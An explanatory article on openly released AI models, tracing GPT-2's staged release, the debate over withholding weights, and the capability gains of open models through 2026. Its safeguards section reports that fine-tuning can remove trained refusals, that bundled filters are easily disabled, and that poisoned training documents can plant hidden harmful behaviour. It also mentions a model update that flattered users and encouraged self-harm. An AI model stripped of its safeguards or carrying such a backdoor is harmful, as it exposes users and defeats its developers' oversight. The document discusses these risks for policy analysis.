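# Openly released AI models since GPT-2 and the arguments for restricting them

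## What does it mean to release a model openly?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run without going through the company that made it. The name comes from the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and users reach it only through an app or a paid online service. Both kinds are widely used. Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than three million public models by December 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网, 2026). Developers, researchers and governments have argued over whether to publish the weights of the most capable models since 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

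### Language models and their weights

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "she put the kettle on the", a good model gives "stove" a high probability and "treaty" a very low one. To write, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the prediction again. This process produces both chatbot answers and computer code. Image generators work differently, but they also consist of learned weights, and their developers face the same choices about release.

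The model calculates these probabilities using a very large set of numbers, called its parameters. Nearly all of them are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, defines as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. The training software takes a stretch of real text, compares the model's prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. As the average error falls over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and methods of solving problems, because these help with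 prediction.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²² operations. Leading models need far more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training one takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the trained model without paying to develop it.

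An openly released model may still be too big to run at home. In October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of a model with a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up two terabytes, and running the model requires a server with many chips. Much smaller models, with under a billion parameters, account for 83% of downloads on Hugging Face where the model's size is known, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%, according to a Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

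Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It costs far less than the long first stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from stronger models. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and to teach it to decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again for a hospital's scans, a minority language, or a purpose its developer would not have allowed.

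### From unreleased to fully open

Publishing the weights is one of several options, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The table below follows the same order.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Read whatever the developer publishes about the model | Everything |
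| Vetted access | Send requests, if the developer has approved them | Who gets in, for what purpose and for how long |
| Public service, free or paid | Send requests and sometimes fine-tune through the developer's interface | Filters, monitoring, bans, updates, withdrawal |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study and alter the model on their own machines | Licence terms and future versions |
| Weights with data and code | All of that, and also examine the training data and try to rebuild the model | Licence terms, if any, and future versions |

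Google did not release its image generator Imagen when it announced it in 2022. Claude is available to the public as a service. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 come as downloadable weights, and the American institute Ai2 publishes the weights, data and code for its OLMo models. Solaiman also places staged release on the scale, though it is better understood as a way of moving along it. The developer opens a model in steps, by size, group of users or date, and studies the effects before going further.

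Vetting works much better for a service than for a download. A developer can cut off an approved service user who breaks the rules, but it cannot stop an approved researcher from passing a downloaded file to a colleague. Plans to open a model gradually can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

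### Open-weight and open-source

Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source". The term has a stricter meaning in software, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has extended it to AI. Its Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold training data it cannot share, but must describe that data fully.

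Few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the data requirement. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

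Licences differ too. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build OLMo, sorts them into permissive and custom. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million, and Llama 4's requires products based on the model to carry the words "Built with Llama". Courts have tested few of these terms, but the type of licence can still matter in law. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act may exempt models under an open-source licence from some reporting and oversight duties.

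The risk of misuse depends on whether people can download a model's weights. The licence makes little difference, because a criminal who has the file can ignore its terms. "Open model" is the usual short term for any model with downloadable weights.

### Which safeguards survive release

Much of the protection on a closed model sits outside the model. Separate programs called filters check each request and answer and block harmful ones. Staff monitor use for signs of abuse, check who customers are and ban accounts. If a serious fault appears, the company can change the model for everybody overnight or withdraw it. All of this depends on requests passing through computers the developer controls, and requests to a copy running on someone's own machine never reach them. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems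 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable. Many people use large open models through hosting companies, which can also filter requests and ban users, but customers can avoid those controls by switching hosts or renting hardware to run the model themselves.

Trained refusals are different, because fine-tuning has written them into the weights, so users who download the model receive them and can also alter them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this laborious. Once one person has done it, others can download the result, and thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Users can also weaken refusals by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites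 research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data had that effect. This acknowledgement is significant because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.ai, publishes the GLM models and has a commercial interest in defending openness.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a sturdier protection, because the model then learns less that could be misused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that this resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times as well as defences added after training, with some risk to useful abilities. Casper and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific domain, and they leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

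Users can sometimes get harmful answers from closed models too, by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. The advantage of a closed model is that its developer can then notice the pattern, fix the weakness and shut the user's account.

### Why nobody can undo a release

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models that show the difference. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If testers had found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August, the company could have released a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or withdrawn the copies people already had. People were downloading the model more than three million times a month.

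A model's weights are an ordinary file, and every copy works as well as the original with no connection to the developer. Hugging Face and similar sites can delete a model, which puts it out of reach of many casual users, but a determined person needs only one surviving copy. A developer that withholds a harmless model by mistake can therefore release it later, but one that publishes a dangerous model cannot take it back. This is a good reason to test thoroughly before publishing. However, it doesn't show how likely a dangerous release is, and delaying a harmless model can mean losing substantial benefits, because open models have real uses.

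### What openness offers

Privacy is the most obvious advantage of open models. A hospital or a ministry can run one on its own machines without sending records to an outside company. Open models also tend to be cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares prices on security tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Those are list prices for a hosted service. People who run a model themselves have to provide the hardware, and in a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as an obstacle.

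Users can also adapt an open model to needs that no large company would bother to serve. By December 2026 developers had built more than 170,000 variants of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, 凤凰网 reported. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

Outside researchers also benefit, since some work on how models function and how to make them safer requires the weights. But an openly released model is still harder to check than open-source software. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that even users who have the weights, data and code must trust the developer. Training twice on the same data does not produce the same weights, few outsiders could afford to repeat the training, and a handful of poisoned documents in a dataset too large for anyone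 to read can give the model a hidden harmful behaviour.

Companies and governments value independence from suppliers. Once they hold a model, nobody else can change it, withdraw it or raise its price. Hugging Face (2026) links governments' interest in open models to sovereignty, because governments can fine-tune the models on local data, under their own laws, and run them on domestic hardware. Some supporters make the broader political argument that a few companies should not control such a powerful technology.

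### Danger, added danger and the value of holding back

People who argue for restriction often treat three claims as one: that a model is dangerous, that releasing it openly adds to the danger, and that withholding it would help. Each claim needs different evidence.

To show that a model is dangerous, a tester has to show that it helps people do harm, for instance that people with the model get further with a harmful task than people without it. Releasing such a model openly may still add little danger if people can get the same help from a search engine, an older open model or a closed service with weak filters. Judging the added danger, which researchers call marginal risk, therefore requires a comparison with what people can already get. This comparison is hard to make in practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable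 amount of risk, can add up to a large increase.

Whether withholding a model helps depends on how soon someone else openly releases an equally capable one. If a rival does so three weeks later, withholding has delayed open access by three weeks. A longer delay is more useful, and AISI describes it as time for people who defend computer networks to prepare, provided that they have access to the closed model and use the time to repair their systems. Meanwhile, hospitals that cannot send their records to an outside company and researchers who need the weights cannot use the model.

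## Why was GPT-2 held back, and what happened next?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research lab, announced GPT-2 and published only the smallest of its four versions. It released the others over the next nine months. The researcher Hugh Zhang argued against the decision to withhold them in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He said it was the first time an AI lab had refused to publish its work in the name of safety.

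### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its training text came from 8 million web pages and filled 40 gigabytes. To exclude low-quality pages, OpenAI used only those that people had linked to on the discussion site Reddit and other users had rated well. A user typed the start of a passage and GPT-2 continued it, rather than replying as a chatbot would.

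The results could stay coherent for a page or more. In OpenAI's best-known example, the user wrote an opening about scientists who had found a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued it as a news story and named the species. Zhang noticed that the animals had one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. OpenAI itself reported that GPT-2 repeated phrases, changed the subject for no reason and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Getting a good sample usually took a few attempts. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects.

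OpenAI measured the advance partly by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from the wider passage around it, GPT-2 scored 8.6. The previous record was 99, and people score between 1 and 2. Accuracy improved less. GPT-2 guessed the right word 63% of the time, up from 59%, while people are right more than 95% of the time. GPT-2 could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little without any training for those tasks, though specialised systems did much better.

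### Why OpenAI withheld the full model

OpenAI named four ways in which people might misuse a model like GPT-2:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating others online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, which is the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money

People could already do all of these things by hand, but OpenAI expected language models to make them cheaper and easier to do in bulk. It did not estimate how likely each misuse was or how soon it might happen. It also listed benefits, including writing assistants and better translation.

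Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, but OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It did not expect the model to stay out of reach for long, because other researchers had the skill to reproduce it and publish the result. OpenAI argued that withholding the model would limit who could do so first and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences. It also hoped to start a debate about publication like those that biologists and computer security researchers had been having for years.

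This argument holds even if GPT-2 was not very dangerous, as long as there was some chance of harm and some good use for the extra time. In February, OpenAI was vague about how it would use that time. It published no plan for releasing the full model and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

### Four releases in nine months

In May, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-2 in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, sets out the timetable.

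| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's main reasons for releasing this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) | 8% | Researchers could experiment with it, at less risk of misuse |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | 23% | Many others could already train an equivalent, and the risk was well below that of the full model |
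| August | 774 million (first given as 762 million) | 50% | OpenAI had seen useful applications and no misuse, and other groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the August version's, and OpenAI had no strong evidence of misuse |

The reported sizes changed because OpenAI had miscounted the parameters. The models stayed the same, so the "117M" and "345M" versions in older articles are the ones now called 124M and 355M.

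In May OpenAI published the factors it had weighed. It considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human effort this took, and when others were likely to publish something similar. It also considered evidence of actual use, expert guesses about uses it could not see, and demand from people who wanted the model for good purposes. OpenAI did not say what findings would have stopped a release. Along with the 355M model, it published about 250,000 samples of text from each version so that outsiders could work on detection. It also began sharing the two larger models privately with selected partners.

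By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size copy. It had also found that the model's text was hard to detect and that readers often believed it, and it wrote that such evidence made it more cautious. It still released the 774M version. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that OpenAI had seen people use the smaller models to complete code, correct grammar and answer medical questions, and had judged that the benefits of a further release outweighed the risks.

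When OpenAI released the full model in November, other developers had already released larger ones. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release. By then, withholding GPT-2 could have prevented little harm.

### What the partner studies found

Four institutions studied the unreleased models under a non-commercial legal agreement. Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how useful GPT-2 could be to extremists. The University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether fine-tuning made GPT-2's text harder to detect.

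In the first Cornell study, by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, while 83% judged real articles from the *New York Times* credible. A person had generated the samples and chosen which ones readers saw, which OpenAI said simulated how disinformation campaigns work. The result therefore applies to a person working with GPT-2, and doesn't show that the model could run a campaign unattended.

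Cornell then compared three sizes of the model, asking people to rate the credibility of the text out of 10. The 355M version scored 6.07, the 774M version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI concluded that the last step up in size added little, and this made it more willing to release the full model. That reasoning is sound but incomplete. The larger increase, 0.65 points, came with the 774M version, which OpenAI had published in August, before it had these results. Credibility ratings also leave out some things that matter to a propagandist, such as the number of attempts needed to get usable text. If a larger model needs two attempts and a smaller one needs five, the larger model saves labour even if readers rate the chosen samples the same.

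Researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models wrote propaganda for each ideology. Automatic detectors performed poorly on this text, although they could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a machine to write it. The study demonstrated a kind of misuse that requires the model's weights, but it did not establish that extremist groups lacked propaganda or would gain followers from more of it.

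OpenAI did the main work on detection itself, fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. The detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the largest version of GPT-2. Simpler methods did worse as the versions got larger. Solaiman and colleagues report that a basic classifier, which used only the frequencies of words and word pairs, was 88% accurate on unrestricted samples from the smallest version and 74% accurate on those from the largest.

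A rate of 95% is too low for automatic filtering. Suppose a website receives 10,000 articles, of which 100 are machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 95 of the machine-written articles and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so 84% of the articles it flags are genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch nearly all the machine-written articles and wrongly flag about ten genuine ones. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy, and noted that people could evade detectors by fine-tuning the generator or changing how they sampled from it.

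The detection work also gave OpenAI a reason to publish. Detectors became more accurate and robust when researchers trained them on text from larger models, and in November OpenAI said that releasing the full model would help with detection. Critics had been making that argument since February.

### Why the absence of misuse proved little

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but it had found no code or instructions for such uses and no actual cases.

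This finding rested mainly on monitoring public discussions. Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of misuse in online forums, which they attributed to the news coverage in February. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Such monitoring can pick up amateurs who boast or ask for help, but it is much less likely to reveal a professional spammer or a government agency. Solaiman and colleagues warn that state-backed groups are especially hard to observe. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could train their own model without waiting for a release.

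Text generated by GPT-2 could also have circulated unrecognised, because detectors were unreliable. For the first six months, the public could download only versions with less than a quarter of the full model's parameters, so the lack of observed misuse in that time was weak evidence of what people would do with the full model. Monitoring therefore could not show whether the delay was working, as its supporters could argue, or had never been needed, as its opponents could argue.

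Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, revisited the decision five years later. According to Willison's (2024) summary, Clark concluded that people may foresee a risk correctly but misjudge when it will arrive.

### Students and other labs build their own

Estimates of how long OpenAI's lead would last appeared within days of the announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, used public figures to estimate what a replication would require. The original GPT had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, so a model ten times the size would need about 80 chips, or ten rented servers at roughly $5,300 each for the month. The total would be about $50,000, or perhaps twice that allowing for mistakes. Howard expected a replication to take at least a couple of months.

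Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was among the first to try to replicate GPT-2. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) reports that Leahy spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of personal money on the project. Training required expensive computing power, which Google provided free through a programme for researchers. On 6 June Leahy announced that the model would go online on 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to release it.

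On 13 June Leahy cancelled the release. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff had been friendly but not decisive. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, changed Leahy's mind. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns, even when a particular concern seemed mistaken.

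The copy also performed poorly. In an *Addendum* of the same date, Leahy gives its perplexity on LAMBADA as 109, against GPT-2's 8.6, which was worse than the record GPT-2 had broken. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but the copy was worse because its training settings differed from OpenAI's, which had not been published in full. Replication was therefore less certain to succeed than some of OpenAI's critics supposed. But Leahy believed the faults were easy to fix, and decided against publishing even the weak version, partly because others could have used it as a head start.

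Researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 released only part of Grover, a model that both writes and detects fake news, to the public. They put the code and the smaller versions online and gave the weights of the largest to more than 30 research teams after vetting the applicants. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, argued in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019) that a serious adversary could build something bigger, since the largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, and that people working on defences needed the strongest generator they could get. Grover could recognise its own articles with 92% to 97% accuracy and GPT-2's with 96%. Zellers was not satisfied with the vetting, which took a lot of time and followed rules the team had made up itself.

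OpenAI recorded that Hugging Face had also decided not to release its large conversational model, and that the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs had published only a 345M-parameter version of its text generator, citing the model sizes already available. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's decision influenced others, although all of these groups were already inclined to care about misuse.

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, published a full-size copy of GPT-2, including its weights. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. The students collected their own version of the training data and adapted the code from Grover, changing little apart from the training objective. Their copy had similar perplexity to GPT-2 on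 most test sets. They argued that so many people could do the same that withholding the model protected nobody, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

A comparable model was thus available to everyone about six months after OpenAI's announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released its own. OpenAI had kept back its weights, training code and data, but the students were able to replace them using a published paper, another lab's code and a grant of free computing power. Their dataset, OpenWebText, remained in use longer than the model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports close to 500,000 downloads a month. The computing cost also fell quickly, and Willison notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes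 for $20.

### The argument over the decision

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had given selected journalists details in advance, on condition that they all wait until the same time to publish. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* attributes the burst of alarming stories on 14 February to this arrangement. Anima Anandkumar, a prominent machine-learning researcher, accused the lab of using danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton (2019), writing on the blog *Approximately Correct*, thought OpenAI's worries might be sincere but considered the work an ordinary step that any of dozens of labs could have taken within a month or two. He asked what withholding it achieved if that was the case.

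A reader replied that OpenAI had answered this question in its announcement: it expected others to catch up and wanted to use the time before they did. Lipton responded that addressing an objection is different from answering it convincingly. Howard defended the attention better, arguing that GPT-2 contained no great technical novelty but astonished people outside the field, and that people often take something seriously once they have seen that it is possible. The coverage was overblown and the model was a real advance, so both sides had a point, but neither fact settles whether OpenAI should have published the weights.

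The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made the more damaging criticism that OpenAI had published a list of possible harms without properly assessing them, and had let journalists try the full model while academics who could have checked the claims had no access. Others doubted that the model was dangerous. Zhang found nothing among OpenAI's samples that a malicious person could use without changes, and Zellers argued that propaganda has to stick to its intended message, which these models could not do without a lot of human help.

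OpenAI's partner studies later answered part of this criticism, but these studies came after the decision they might have justified. Eric Zelikman, then a student at Stanford, replied more directly in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He argued that GPT-2's worst faults showed up in long texts, while many forms of manipulation need only short ones. His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support, which can be done with thousands of two-sentence comments. In the American dispute over net neutrality, someone had flooded the regulator with fake public comments, which could be identified because they followed almost the same template. A language model could have written each one differently.

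Zhang argued mainly that secrecy is the wrong remedy for this kind of technology. Society has to restrict weapons that destroy things physically, because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but deceptive technologies lose much of their power once people know about them. Stalin's censors could remove enemies from photographs because few viewers knew that photographs could be faked, whereas Photoshop had done little damage in thirty years because everybody knew. Zelikman answered that people use pictures mostly to support what they tell each other, while language is how they tell it. If nobody could trust that a comment came from a person, websites would have to verify identities, or readers would have to listen only to people they knew, and the internet would lose something valuable either way. This is a serious objection to Zhang's optimism but a weaker argument for withholding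 GPT-2, since Zelikman also expected a copy to appear online within a few months.

Critics also warned of harm to research. Most language research at the time built on openly published models, and EFF feared that companies with commercial reasons for secrecy would follow OpenAI's example and cite safety as grounds for withholding theirs. Howard added that a foreign government planning to interfere in an election could easily spend $100,000 on its own model, so the restriction instead hindered small organisations that might have studied the threat or built defences but could not afford a model of their own. Zelikman accepted much of this and suggested giving the model to non-profit institutions under contract. OpenAI did something similar with only four partners.

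Howard nevertheless saw a case for delay, based on a comparison with computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw normally gives the people affected time to prepare before publishing the details. OpenAI had made the same comparison when it called its decision "responsible disclosure". EFF rejected the analogy for two reasons. A software company can fix its product during the delay, but no similar fix could stop readers from believing false text. Security researchers also commit to publishing eventually, which OpenAI had not done. The staged release answered the second objection, at least in practice. The first remained, because the most obvious use of the delay was to build detectors, and outsiders wanted the full model for that work. After setting out both sides, Howard admitted to not knowing whether OpenAI should publish.

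The remaining argument for OpenAI was more about setting a precedent than about GPT-2's own dangers. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, someone had to create them. Zelikman likewise thought it better to work out the rules on a model whose misuse would do limited damage. Lipton also wanted to discuss such rules but thought OpenAI had spoiled the discussion by mixing it with publicity. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might give later developers an alternative to publishing everything at once.

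## How capable have open models become since GPT-2?

In late 2019 GPT-2 was one of the best language models that anyone could download, and it could continue a news story for about a page. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the leading open model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It can write a large program, run it, read the error messages and correct the code over many rounds. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained further to make K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion according to Tunguz (2026), or nearly 1,900 times as many, but size explains only part of the improvement.

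### Why no single test covers the whole period

OpenAI judged GPT-2 mainly by how well it predicted text, using tests such as LAMBADA, a word-guessing test on which it scored 63%. Developers now use harder standard tests, called benchmarks, on which GPT-2 would do little better than guessing. An early example is MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020. Guessing gives 25%. Even after fine-tuning on other multiple-choice questions, GPT-2 scored only 32%. By 2024, Meta reported about 87% for its open model Llama 3.1 405B, and the best models scored too similarly for the test to rank them.

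Harder tests also became too easy, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written by specialists. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran it on two open Chinese models for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 91% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90%, compared with 95.5% for the best closed model in the comparison. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that benchmarks typically become too easy within one to three years.

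*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history into eras of scaling, reasoning and agents, and uses a separate set of tests for each. On the scaling tests, where the best result of the era counts as 100, the open model Llama 2-70B scored 39.9 in 2023 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 at the end of 2024. On the agent tests, Kimi K2.6 scored 56.3 in 2026. Scores cannot be compared across eras, because Kimi K2.6 is a much better model than DeepSeek-V3 but faced harder tests.

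### How Epoch AI joins the tests together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models from different years on one scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI and researchers from Google DeepMind, which funded the paper. It adapts a technique from school testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams.

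Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Ten extra points multiply the odds of success by about eight on ARC-AGI and about two on WeirdML.

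Epoch AI uses software to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope at once, looking for values that fit all the known scores, so nobody has to decide how difficult a benchmark is. This works because different tests have models in common. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's results show how much harder the second test is, which makes it possible to compare the old and new models. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to have an ECI, because a score near zero or 100% provides little information about capability.

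Epoch AI arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the scale, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Scores can change after a model's release because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results. For example, its pages from different dates list GPT-5 mini at 142 and at 146.

Each ECI comes with a range. Under the current method, this is a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the model's true capability if the formula and its assumptions are right. The scores below are from May 2026, when Epoch AI instead estimated the range by refitting the index to random samples of the benchmark results. Most ranges are 7 to 11 points wide, so a difference of a point or two between models means little. Neither method accounts for the possibility that a developer trained its model to do well on the tests.

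### The open models in order

The table lists notable open models since GPT-2. Epoch AI produced the ECI scores, shown with their ranges in brackets, and the estimates of training compute from OPT-175B onwards. GPT-2's training compute is given only to an order of magnitude because OpenAI did not publish a figure. A dash means no figure was available.

| Released | Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
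|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI, US | 1.5 billion | about 10²¹ | – |
| June 2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI, international | 6 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | – |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta, US | 175 billion | 4.3 × 10²³ | – |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience, international | 176 billion | 3.7 × 10²³ | – |
| Feb 2023 | LLaMA-65B | Meta, US | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 109 (107–113) |
| July 2023 | Llama 2-70B | Meta, US | 70 billion | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113 (109–117) |
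| Apr 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral, France | 141 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 121 (114–125) |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129 (126–134) |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 (130–138) |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 671 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 140 (137–145) |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 update | DeepSeek, China | 671 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 (139–148) |
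| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B update | Alibaba, China | 235 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 (142–153) |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | 117 billion | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 (135–148) |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | 671 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 (143–152) |
| Apr 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI, China | 1 trillion | – | 152 (148–159) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion | – | – |
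| Oct 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 816 billion | – | – |
| Nov 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion | – | – |

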